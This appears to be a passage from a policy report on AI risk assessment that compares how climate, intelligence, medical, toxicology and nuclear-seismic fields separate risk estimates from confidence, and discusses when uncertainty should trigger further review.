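### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), the CSET brief with the half-hidden die, proposes a way to report ambiguity without first choosing a rule for acting on it. Its two measures, Belief and Plausibility, come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence.

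Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For a star on the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn also converts the assessment to an ordinary probability, C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

The same probability can therefore reflect very different states of knowledge. Suppose officials hear of a 10% chance that Model B is the dangerous kind, which has a 9.1% chance of causing harm.

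| Evidence about B | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Very thin | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% | 91% |

Officials who see only the probability can't tell these apart, so Lohn wants them to ask separately about the evidence for the harm and the evidence against it.

The answers might also show what a disagreement is about. In one study of extinction from AI by 2100, a sceptical group gave a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave 0.25. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics put 0.4995 on no catastrophe and the concerned group put 0.0015 on it. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. The study didn't measure this, and the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

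Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain of safety, while another is 20% and 80% certain. The Plausibility of catastrophe is about 4% under Dempster's rule, which spreads the conflict between the experts across the other results. It is 32% under Yager's rule, which counts the conflict as ignorance. Both rules assume independent experts. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for two experts who have read the same articles. In one of the brief's examples, both experts put 0.7 on ignorance. Pooling leaves it at 0.7, while Dempster's and Yager's rules reduce it to about 0.5 because they treat the second expert's answer as new evidence.

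Lohn concedes that the methods can give paradoxical results, and that experts may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability because they have had less practice. Lohn also expects high ignorance to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could motivate more aggressive policy. Such numbers call for care. With no evidence either way, the Plausibility of any catastrophe is 100%, so an official who read Plausibility as a risk level would rank the least studied dangers highest.

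The worst-case rule has a similar effect on these figures. Releasing B has an expected loss of 10 when the evidence is thorough. When the evidence is very thin, the chance that B is dangerous could be as high as 91%, so the worst-case loss rises to about 83 (0.91 × 91 + 0.09 × 1) and the rule calls for safeguards. Belief and Plausibility are therefore best suited to separate reporting, where they show officials how much of an estimate rests on evidence, but they don't settle what to do about the missing evidence.

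### When learning widens the range

Some critics think aversion to ambiguity leads to absurd behaviour once people start learning. Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone using the worst-case rule prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which has exactly a 2/3 chance of winning, to a bet on "black or yellow", which might have only a 1/3 chance.

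Suppose this person then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of black was exactly 1/3, but it could now be anything from 1/3 to 1, because the urn may contain no red balls. The chance of red could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Under the worst-case rule, the person now prefers black and abandons the original plan. Anyone who foresees this reversal may prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, and may even pay to avoid finding out.

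Sticking to the plan by willpower creates a different problem, because it lets money already spent affect the decision, a mistake economics students learn to avoid. Suppose the person could have paid in advance to add a prize for yellow. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, someone who paid will bet on red and someone who didn't will bet on black, though both face the same remaining choice.

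Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that this is a trade-off, not a sign of irrationality. A theory can combine any two of complete freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and consistent plans, but it can't combine all three. Reasonable people may differ about which to give up. On this view, information still has positive value under ambiguity. A person refuses it only because ignorance helps them keep to a plan, and they wouldn't need to refuse it if they could commit to the plan another way.

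Institutions can often make that commitment. Before a test begins, a developer can publish which results will lead to which actions. It then has less reason to avoid the test for fear of how it will react to the results.

Statisticians call it dilation when a range of probabilities widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be. The urn doesn't quite qualify, since the chance of black falls to exactly zero if the ball is yellow, but an AI test could. Suppose experts agree that a model has a 50% chance of possessing a dangerous ability. They run a test that is equally accurate for models with and without the ability, but they know only that its accuracy is between 50% (no better than a coin toss) and 95%. Their single estimate of 50% then widens to a range of 50% to 95% after a positive result, or 5% to 50% after a negative one.

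An institution that looked only at the upper end of the range would become more worried after a positive result and no less worried after a negative one, so it would have no reason to run the test. If it ordered another review every time a range widened, it might never finish. But the experts have still learned something, since a positive result can only raise the estimate and a negative one can only lower it. They just don't know how accurate the test is. If they first try it on models whose abilities they already know and find that it is 90% accurate, a positive result will move the estimate to 90% and a negative one will move it to 10%.

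Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, proposes that when new information arrives, people should keep the conditional beliefs they are more confident in and give up only those they are less confident in. Here the relevant conditional belief is what a positive result would imply about the model, so it helps to establish that before running the test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it, so it is wise to refuse. In an experiment, nobody can change the urn, so the same caution is a mistake. AI risk includes both kinds of situation. Criminals can look for whatever weakness a developer failed to test, and a company can choose which results to show a regulator. Against such opponents, worst-case reasoning can be a good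 strategy even for someone who doesn't mind ambiguity. The case for it is weaker when the unknown is a fixed fact that nobody is manipulating, such as how often a particular piece of advice helps a novice.

### When caution has uncertain costs

All the results for Model B assume that safeguards cost exactly 50 units. The guarantee from Andrews and Chen also depends on a safe default with a known cost. The cost of withholding an AI system is rarely known. For example, if defenders would have used the system to find security holes, nobody knows how many attacks they will fail to prevent without it.

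Suppose the loss from caution has a 70% chance of being 20 units and a 30% chance of being 120. The average is still 50, but the worst case is now 120, which is higher than the 91 from releasing B, so the worst-case rule recommends release. The smooth model also recommends release, because with the fourth-power curve the equivalent loss from caution rises to about 89, compared with 51.2 for release. An institution that dislikes ambiguity has to apply that dislike to both options, and it may end up less cautious than one that compares averages.

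Ambiguity aversion can weaken precaution in another way. In *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) distinguish between self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller (such as a sprinkler that limits fire damage), and self-protection, which makes a loss less likely (such as safer wiring). Under their assumptions, ambiguity aversion increases spending on self-insurance against an ordinary loss but can reduce spending on self-protection.

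Someone averse to ambiguity acts as if the loss were more probable than their average estimate. Suppose wiring reduces the probability of fire by one percentage point, whatever the true probability is. The benefit is then the same as before. But the owner has to pay for the wiring in every case, including the one where the house burns down and money is scarce. An owner who gives that case more weight finds the payment more painful. With only two outcomes, the amount they would pay per unit of probability is

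[u(w) − u(w_L)] / [p̂u′(w_L) + (1 − p̂)u′(w)],

where w is wealth without the loss, w_L is wealth after it, u is the value of wealth, u′ is the value of a little more wealth, and p̂ is the probability of loss on which the person acts. Take someone whose wealth would fall from 100 to 20 and who values wealth by its logarithm. Acting on a 10% probability, they would pay about 1.15 units for a one-point reduction. If ambiguity leads them to act on 30%, they would pay only about 0.73.

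This result probably applies only weakly to AI safeguards. It depends on the precaution being much more painful to pay for after a disaster, which matters less if the cost is small compared with a company's or a country's resources. It also assumes that the precaution reduces the probability equally in every scenario, whereas safeguards on Model B prevent an expected loss of 91 if the model is dangerous and only 1 if it is safe. Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion increases preventive effort when the effort is worth more in the less favourable scenarios, as it is here. The result does show that a more ambiguity-averse institution will not always take more precautions, contrary to a common assumption.

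### The precautionary principle

Laws and policies usually express concern about ambiguity through the precautionary principle, as the EU's Code of Practice does in one of its recitals. The principle's mild form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing protection against serious harm. Stronger forms prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because both action and inaction can cause serious harm. It would forbid releasing a cybersecurity model because criminals might misuse it, and forbid withholding the model because hospitals might suffer attacks it could have prevented. Sunstein suggests that people miss this because they focus on one danger and forget the others.

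Defenders have replied by limiting when the principle applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds on John Rawls's conditions for choosing by the worst case. The principle applies when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic threats, which excludes, for example, the fear that dropping a pencil will destroy the world.

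Whether Model B meets Gardiner's conditions depends on the evidence for its 90% and 10% odds. If the odds come from thorough tests, they are reliable and the argument for using the worst case fails. If they are guesses, the condition that probabilities be unreliable may hold. The condition about forgone gains is easier to meet for a filter that blocks a few questions about pathogens than for a decision to withhold a model that could speed up medical research. Gardiner's conditions can therefore support modest safeguards on a system without supporting a ban on it.

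Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answers Sunstein with a requirement of consistency. A version of the precautionary principle can recommend a precaution only if it would not also reject that precaution for the harm it might cause. Among the precautions that pass, Steel prefers the less costly. If a scientifically plausible route to serious harm is enough to restrict the cybersecurity model, the same standard has to apply to the attacks that the restriction might allow. This prevents an institution from demanding proof of one danger while accepting speculation about the other. It's possible that no precaution will pass, and when there are grave risks on both sides, the institution has to look for a different measure, such as giving defenders early access.

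The principle also needs a boundary, and people may be unsure which systems fall within it. McClelland (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that might be able to suffer in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. Supporters of precaution recommend fairly cheap protections for any system whose chance of sentience is above some threshold. McClelland objects that estimates of that chance have such large margins of error that nobody can confidently say which systems are above the threshold.

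A rule that responds to uncertainty itself faces the same objection. Some philosophers propose not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain, which avoids the need to estimate a probability. But McClelland notes that people disagree even about whether they are uncertain: some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models, and others don't. A review trigger must also separate confident from unconfident assessments. A mistake does less harm here, though, because a misclassified system gets an unnecessary review instead of a ban, and the review itself may settle the disagreement. McClelland proposes asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, because research can currently answer that question but not whether the system is conscious.

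## What have other fields learned from joining or separating risk and confidence?

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and medical panels report the quality of their evidence separately from their predictions or recommendations. Toxicologists instead build their uncertainty into the safe dose. Earthquake specialists working for nuclear plants adjust the depth of their studies, so their procedure is the closest precedent for a review trigger.

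### The climate panel's two scales

The 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used scales for confidence and likelihood that were easy to confuse. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, while "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. The IPCC's working groups also expressed uncertainty differently. IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) records that the physical science group mostly used likelihood, the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the group on reducing emissions described only the evidence and the agreement among experts.

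*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) removed the numbers from the confidence scale. Authors instead rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings support one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Likelihood has its own scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Under the guidance, authors should not treat confidence as a probability, or write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows.

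The guidance also limits how precise a poorly supported finding may be. If scientists barely understand a process, they describe the evidence and agreement and assign no confidence level. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they may add a confidence level. They should give a probability for an outcome only when their confidence in it is high or very high, in which case they don't have to state the confidence.

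This prevents false precision, but it leaves the least understood dangers without a probability, so an official who compares probabilities may overlook them. Mastrandrea and colleagues try to limit the problem by asking authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences and to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern. An AI developer that followed the same rule would give no probability for a danger like Model B's, so it would need another way to make sure the danger is considered.

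In 2017 Katharine Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, several of whom had helped write the guidance, reviewed the assessment that followed it. They found that its author teams interpreted the relationship between confidence and likelihood in different ways, often without explaining how.

Readers have trouble even with the likelihood scale alone. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. People tended to read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. Confidence levels can't be clarified this way because they have no numerical ranges.

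### Confidence in intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to choose likelihood terms from a fixed list. They may also state a confidence level, based on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources. But they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

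The list of terms overlaps with the IPCC's, but the numbers don't match.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |

A 30% chance is "unlikely" on both scales, but a 60% chance is "likely" only on the intelligence analysts' scale. If an AI developer calls a danger "very unlikely" without giving a number, readers have to guess which scale applies.

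The rule about putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences followed years of confusion. The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which was badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define it, so agencies adopted different criteria. Some looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while others also counted assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the possibility of deception. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director told analysts on the most important reports to state likelihood and confidence separately.

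That did not solve the problem. National Intelligence University (2024), a paper written in 2019, describes continued disagreement among analysts and agencies about what confidence levels mean, and an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most reports. Such a habit would make confidence levels useless for deciding what to review, because a trigger set at "low" would almost never lead to a review and one set at "moderate" would lead to one nearly every time.

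The paper also shows that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. An analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because an extreme probability needs strong support. For a rare harm, that support can come from general experience, which is why doctors can rate a new allergy pill as low-risk after only forty trials. When an AI assessor reports a tiny risk with low confidence, a reader should ask what experience with similar systems supports that estimate.

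Readers appear to do better when confidence is explained clearly. Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), divided confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might change the judgment. In an experiment, each of these had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. The confusion in government may therefore come more from the vague label than from an inability to understand two kinds of uncertainty. For a review trigger, the most useful of these measures is how far new information might change the judgment, since an assessment can rest on poor evidence that no available test would improve.

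### Strong medical advice on weak evidence

Many medical panels use a system called GRADE to separate their description of the evidence from their recommendations. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 2007. As WHO describes the method, reviewers first rate the quality of the evidence, starting randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low". They lower the rating for flawed study design, imprecise or inconsistent results, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies for reasons such as a very large effect or an effect that grows with the dose.

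The panel then makes a strong or conditional recommendation based on the quality of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, cost, fairness and feasibility. Low-quality evidence should usually lead to a conditional recommendation, but panels often make strong ones anyway. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined the WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012 that graded both evidence quality and recommendation strength. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) rested on evidence that warranted low confidence (95) or very low confidence (65).

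A strong recommendation on weak evidence is not always a mistake. GRADE's developers describe five situations that can justify one, which Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, illustrate with real cases:

- A patient's life is in danger and a treatment might help. Doctors give a toxic antifungal drug for a widespread infection because it may reduce deaths.
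- The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established. Surgeons avoid a form of anaesthesia for cataract operations that can cause bleeding behind the eye.
- Two options seem about equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. Doctors treat a stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before they consider radiation or removing the stomach.
- Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful. Doctors don't prescribe thyroid hormones for a mild deficiency that the hormones don't relieve.
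- The benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic. Cardiologists avoid combining two kinds of blood-thinning drug because of the risk of serious bleeding.

Doubt alone doesn't justify strong advice in any of these situations. There must also be a reason to favour one option, such as an alternative with little downside or a much worse possible outcome on one side. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives an example from pregnancy. Several blood-thinning drugs work about equally well, but indirect evidence suggests that some of the newer ones might harm an unborn child. A guideline therefore recommended against the newer drugs for women who were pregnant or planning to be. The patient loses little by avoiding them, even if the danger turns out not to exist.

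An institution could use a similar test before tightening an AI system's safeguards because of uncertainty. A narrow filter would pass more easily than a decision to withhold a whole model, as it would under Gardiner's conditions for precaution.

Panels do not reliably keep to the five situations. Yao and colleagues examined guidelines from the leading American heart and cancer associations. The heart guidelines contained 232 strong recommendations on low-quality evidence, and only 26 of them fitted one of the five situations. The cancer guidelines contained 122, and 40 of them fitted. Unjustified strong recommendations were more common when a panel described its advice as based on expert consensus. They made up 56% of the heart panels' consensus recommendations on low-quality evidence, compared with 31% of the recommendations they described as evidence-based.

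These panels were also willing to recommend treatment on weak evidence. About 90% of the heart guidelines' strong recommendations on low-quality evidence favoured an intervention. Experts who believe in a treatment may be reluctant to let a low evidence grade weaken their advice. They also have a practical reason to call their advice strong. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports that countries and doctors adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. That study of eight national guidelines found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations had weak evidence or none. Most of these fitted one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines mentioned this.

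GRADE can also leave out much of what decides a recommendation. For *Going into the black box*, Ingold, Gomez and colleagues (2024) observed 16 meetings and interviewed 13 people involved in updating WHO's advice on HIV testing. The evidence reviews focused on whether each approach worked and found little or nothing about cost, feasibility and people's preferences, which the panel also weighed heavily. Panel members filled these gaps with their own judgment, and one interviewee thought that two panels could reach different recommendations from the same evidence. An AI safety committee could have the same problem if it graded its capability tests carefully but guessed how well its safeguards would work.

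Despite these failures, separate grades let outsiders check how panels treat their own doubt. People outside WHO could count its strong recommendations on weak evidence only because WHO had published both grades instead of combining them into a single rating.

### A safe dose with doubt built in

Toxicologists usually can't give people harmful doses of a chemical to test it, so they feed it to animals. They find the highest dose that causes no observed harm and divide it by uncertainty factors to set a safe dose for people. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing by 100. Toxicologists later explained this figure as a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the test animals, multiplied by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others.

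Suppose rats show no harm from a pesticide at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 7.5 milligrams a day for a 15-kilogram child. If the only study was short, or if every tested dose caused some harm, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can divide by up to another 10 for each of these problems.

These factors don't all represent doubt in the same sense. People differ in their sensitivity to chemicals, and more research would not remove that variation. Small animals also tend to tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram than people do, so part of the factor for species corrects a predictable bias. Only the rest protects against ignorance. A safety margin for AI could also combine real variation, predictable bias and ignorance, and an institution that recorded only the total would not know which part further evidence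 could reduce.

WHO's chemical safety programme partly solves this by splitting the factors. It divides the factor of 10 for species differences into 4 for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly the chemical acts in the body. If measurements show that people clear the pesticide as fast as rats do, the 4 becomes 1, and the total falls from 100 to 25. The child's safe dose then rises from 7.5 to 30 milligrams a day. A company can therefore work out in advance how much a successful study would raise the safe dose.

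The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 writes this kind of bargain into law. Congress was concerned that pesticides might harm children in ways that ordinary tests miss, so it required an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children. The EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them. In the example, the extra factor reduces the child's limit to 0.75 milligrams a day until someone supplies such data.

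This rule raises the rating when knowledge is lacking and states how it can be lowered, which gives the company best placed to fill the gap a reason to do so. Its weak point is the word "reliable", because the EPA has to decide when the data are good enough. The agency has reduced or dropped the children's factor for many pesticides, and environmental groups have accused it of doing so too readily.

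There is also a limit to how much doubt the factors can cover. In 2002 an EPA review panel recommended that the total factor not exceed 3,000. It also advised against setting a safe dose when four or more areas of doubt would each need the full factor of 10. Four such factors would divide the tested dose by 10,000, and the result would reflect the missing evidence more than the chemical itself. The proper response then is to get more evidence, so even a field that builds doubt into its ratings has something like a review trigger.

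### When caution compounds

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1988), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser objected to assessors who hide caution in their estimates. The amount of hidden caution differs from one danger to another, so the estimates no longer show which danger is worse.

Suppose a regulator can control only one of two chemicals. The first is well studied and expected to cause 10 deaths a year, with a cautious upper estimate of 15. The second is poorly studied and expected to cause 2, with an upper estimate of 50. If the regulator compares upper estimates, it will control the second chemical and prevent, on average, 8 fewer deaths a year than if it had controlled the first. An AI company with a limited number of security engineers could make the same mistake if it ranked its models by worst-case scores.

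Caution also grows as an assessment gains more steps. Suppose a risk is the product of several independent quantities, each following the lognormal distribution used earlier for rare events, with a 95th percentile three times its median. A cautious assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles together. The table shows the results as multiples of the product of the medians.

| Quantities multiplied | Cautious result | True 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the truth is above the cautious result |
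|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 1.95 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 3.05 | 0.01% |

The assessor probably meant to leave a 5% chance of underestimating the risk. With cautious values for five quantities, that chance is about 1 in 8,500, and the risk estimate is about 80 times the mean. Each value looked reasonable by itself, but nobody decided how cautious the overall estimate should be.

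This matters for models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which multiply many such quantities. If cautious experts supplied a high figure for every input, a scenario described in five steps would look worse than the same scenario described in three. Simulations that sample from the whole range of each input avoid this, provided experts give honest ranges without adding caution.

Adam Finkel, a specialist in risk assessment, replied in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that critics had not shown that official estimates were too high overall, since assessors also leave things out. They may ignore unusually sensitive people, for example, or the combined effect of several chemicals. A few cautious assumptions may only make up for these omissions.

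Very wide uncertainty can also make a cautious estimate too low. With a lognormal distribution, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile when that percentile is more than about 220 times the median, so an assessor who used the 95th percentile would report less than the expected harm.

Finkel's reply weakens the claim that cautious estimates are usually exaggerated, but it doesn't justify building caution into an estimate without disclosing it. If some assumptions raise a figure and some omissions lower it, readers have even more need to see them listed. In 1992 the EPA's deputy administrator, Henry Habicht, told its assessors to present typical as well as high-end estimates. A regulator can then use the typical estimates to compare dangers and the high-end ones to set protective limits.

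### Earthquakes and nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has to withstand earthquakes so rare that nobody has recorded one at the site, so engineers depend on experts to estimate how strongly the ground might shake. In the 1980s, two major studies of the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which proposed four levels of expert study in 1997. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, published in 2018, describes how the levels work now.

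| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two analysts | Little or none | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | Individual conversations | Two or more |
| 3 | Teams of five or more | Formal workshops | Ideally five |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, who each build their own model | Formal workshops | About the same as Level 3 |

At every level, the analysts must consider all the relevant data and methods, record their reasons, and work under independent reviewers who follow the study as it proceeds. From Level 2 up, they also run a preliminary calculation to find which uncertainties affect the result most. Level 3 has three workshops: experts present the important issues and data at the first and defend competing models at the second, and the reviewers question the team about its preliminary model at the third. In a Level 4 study,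 a facilitator combines the separate models, usually with equal weights.

At all four levels, the goal is to find the best estimate and the full range of interpretations that experts can defend. A higher level gives more confidence that the study has found that range, but it does not by itself raise the estimated hazard, which may go up or down. A review trigger likewise increases scrutiny without itself raising the risk estimate.

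The criteria for choosing a level also resemble a review trigger. SSHAC advised sponsors to consider how much an issue affects the final result, how complex and uncertain it is, and how much experts disagree about it. A disputed question that hardly changes the result would therefore not need an elaborate study. This fits value-of-information theory, although SSHAC gave no formula. Sponsors also consider the regulator's concerns, public opinion, money and time.

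In practice, the trigger has been much less precise. SSHAC allowed different levels for different issues within one project, so analysts could study a disputed fault in depth and treat an uncontroversial one briefly. USGS (2009), a review by the US Geological Survey of experience with Levels 3 and 4, reports that no project had done this. The review lists the time available and the sponsor's resources as the first considerations in choosing a level.

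The stakes now matter more than the doubt in setting the level of study. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC required US nuclear plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazards, and every plant now has a Level 3 study to rely on. A plant in a region with few earthquakes gets the same level of study as one near a disputed fault, because an accident at either could be so serious. This rule is simpler and harder to evade, but it gives up the savings that a trigger based on doubt was meant to provide.

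#### What the studies cost and achieved

High-level studies are slow. A Level 4 earthquake study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, took four years and involved 25 experts on its main panels. PEGASOS, a Swiss study, also took four years, with 21 experts. The first Level 3 study, which covered only how shaking spreads through eastern North America, was meant to avoid the expense of Level 4 but also took four years. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 adds the most time, cost and complexity. Level 4 costs somewhat more than Level 3, but the NRC considers the two equally reassuring, so most sponsors choose Level 3.

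The NRC expects higher-level studies to be more complete, easier to defend and less likely to need replacement, but it describes its comparison of the levels as subjective and based on experience. A study that follows every rule can still fail to win approval. Nobody can check the estimates against a long series of extreme earthquakes at one site. Unlike the classical model, which nuclear safety researchers have also used, SSHAC studies don't normally score their experts on questions with known answers. The evidence that SSHAC satisfies regulators is therefore much better than the evidence that it produces accurate ranges.

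The experts are also not very independent of one another. According to USGS, several dozen American specialists understood ground motion well, but only five or six were acknowledged leaders, and the same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. A second expensive study may therefore repeat the assumptions of the first.

Still, some of the reviews changed what people knew. A 1996 study estimated the chance of a volcanic eruption at Yucca Mountain. New magnetic surveys then raised a specific doubt by suggesting that unknown volcanic centres might be buried nearby. The Department of Energy and the NRC agreed to collect more data, including by drilling, which could help to resolve the doubt. Eight experts made completely new assessments, finishing in 2008.

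An implausible upper limit can be a sign that a model needs work. When analysts carried the uncertainty in the Yucca Mountain earthquake study through to events expected once in 100 million years, the study predicted extremely strong shaking. The Department of Energy funded a five-year programme to find out how strong shaking can physically become, rather than simply accepting the figures as a cautious design standard. Part of the work was studying fragile rock formations that strong earthquakes would have destroyed.

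#### Cheaper versions

Engineers have also found ways to avoid a full Level 3 study. *A streamlined approach for the seismic hazard assessment* (Aldama Bustos et al., 2018) describes how a study for the new nuclear plant at Hinkley Point in England combined the flexibility of Level 2 with the Level 3 features that most reassure regulators. The NRC's guidelines similarly allow a Level 2 team to add a workshop or invite a reviewer to its meetings.

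When new data or methods appear, the NRC recommends a quick Level 1 study first. Analysts compare its results with the existing estimate and decide whether to keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. This resembles the two-stage review of Model B, which used a crude test to decide when a second test was worth running. It shares Model B's weakness, since a small team that knows only the published literature may miss what has changed.

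The NRC also tries to stop the expected answer from influencing the study. Early calculations help the experts see which issues matter, but the experts could also use them to aim for a convenient result, such as one that an already approved reactor design can withstand. Analysts therefore show the early results in relative terms, without revealing the actual strength of the shaking. AI evaluators could likewise learn which assumptions have the most effect before they learn whether the model is above its capability threshold.

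### Conditions that AI lacks

A four-year earthquake study is practical for a nuclear plant because the plant runs for decades and faults change so slowly that the study will still describe the hazard when it is finished. A study of one AI model can be out of date within months, as Anthropic found with its biology trial.

The NRC's regional studies offer a partial solution. Experts build one detailed model of the earthquake sources across a large area, and smaller Level 2 studies then adapt it to each site. AI researchers could divide the work similarly. One long study could measure how much advice helps novices, and a short study of each new model could measure how well it gives that advice. This would work only if the long study's results remained valid for new models. A study of written advice might be of little use in assessing a model that can also direct laboratory equipment.

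In toxicology, regulators can control the dose. Reducing exposure tenfold usually reduces the harm, and for many chemicals a small enough dose does no harm. AI has no equivalent of dose, because limiting the number of users does little to prevent harm that one attacker could cause.

Toxicologists have also compared how animals and people respond to many chemicals, so they have some basis for judging whether a factor of 10 is large enough. AI developers have no comparable record of test scores checked against later real-world harm. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer shows how hard it is to justify a particular number without such a record. A tenfold margin for AI would be a policy choice about caution, and the developer should describe it that way.

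Nuclear companies and AI developers also have different financial incentives for scrutiny. A nuclear company pays for a Level 3 study because it needs the regulator's approval, and a cheaper study is likely to lead to a longer review and more work defending the result. Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval, so an inconclusive assessment may cost them less than a thorough one, unless a law, a customer or their own policy makes the release depend on the assessment's result.

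## How could a review trigger be built, and how could it be gamed?

A review trigger needs a signal that appears before the review does, and the people under review shouldn't be able to suppress it easily.

### Five signals

| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | Who could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated confidence | Doubt that an expert notices and admits | Confident mistakes | The expert, or an employer who rewards certainty |
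| Wide spread between experts | Rival interpretations, or evidence that only some experts have | Mistakes the whole panel shares | Whoever chooses the panel |
| A range that crosses a decision threshold | Doubt that could change the decision | Dangers outside a range that is too narrow | The expert who gives the range |
| Poor scores on calibration questions | Assessors whose ranges are unreliable | Unusual difficulty in one particular case | Anyone who writes or leaks the questions |
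| Novelty of the system | Cases where past evidence may not apply | Familiar systems that assessors have misjudged | The developer, who describes what has changed |

Only the threshold signal depends on what the institution has to decide. It flags Model B, whose range includes the 5% threshold, but not a wide disagreement that couldn't change the decision. However, an expert can avoid a review by trimming the top of a range from 5.5% to 4.5%. An institution can make this harder by asking for the parts of the estimate separately, widening the ranges to match the experts' track record, and combining the parts itself.

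A developer that hires five consultants from the same laboratory will probably see little disagreement among them, while a campaign group with one seat on a panel can create a lot. The institution should therefore decide how it will choose experts before it knows their answers. A poor calibration score is evidence about the assessor, not the system, so the remedy may be a different assessor rather than a longer examination by the same one.

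Novelty is the easiest signal to observe, because nobody has to judge the danger first. A July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would have required developers to publish a report with risk assessments for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A developer could try to avoid the requirement by splitting one large change into many small updates. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy made this harder by also requiring an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements. Novelty can also arise outside the model. Caputo and colleagues want assessors to revisit a released system when, for example, someone discovers a new jailbreak or a skilled new malicious group appears.

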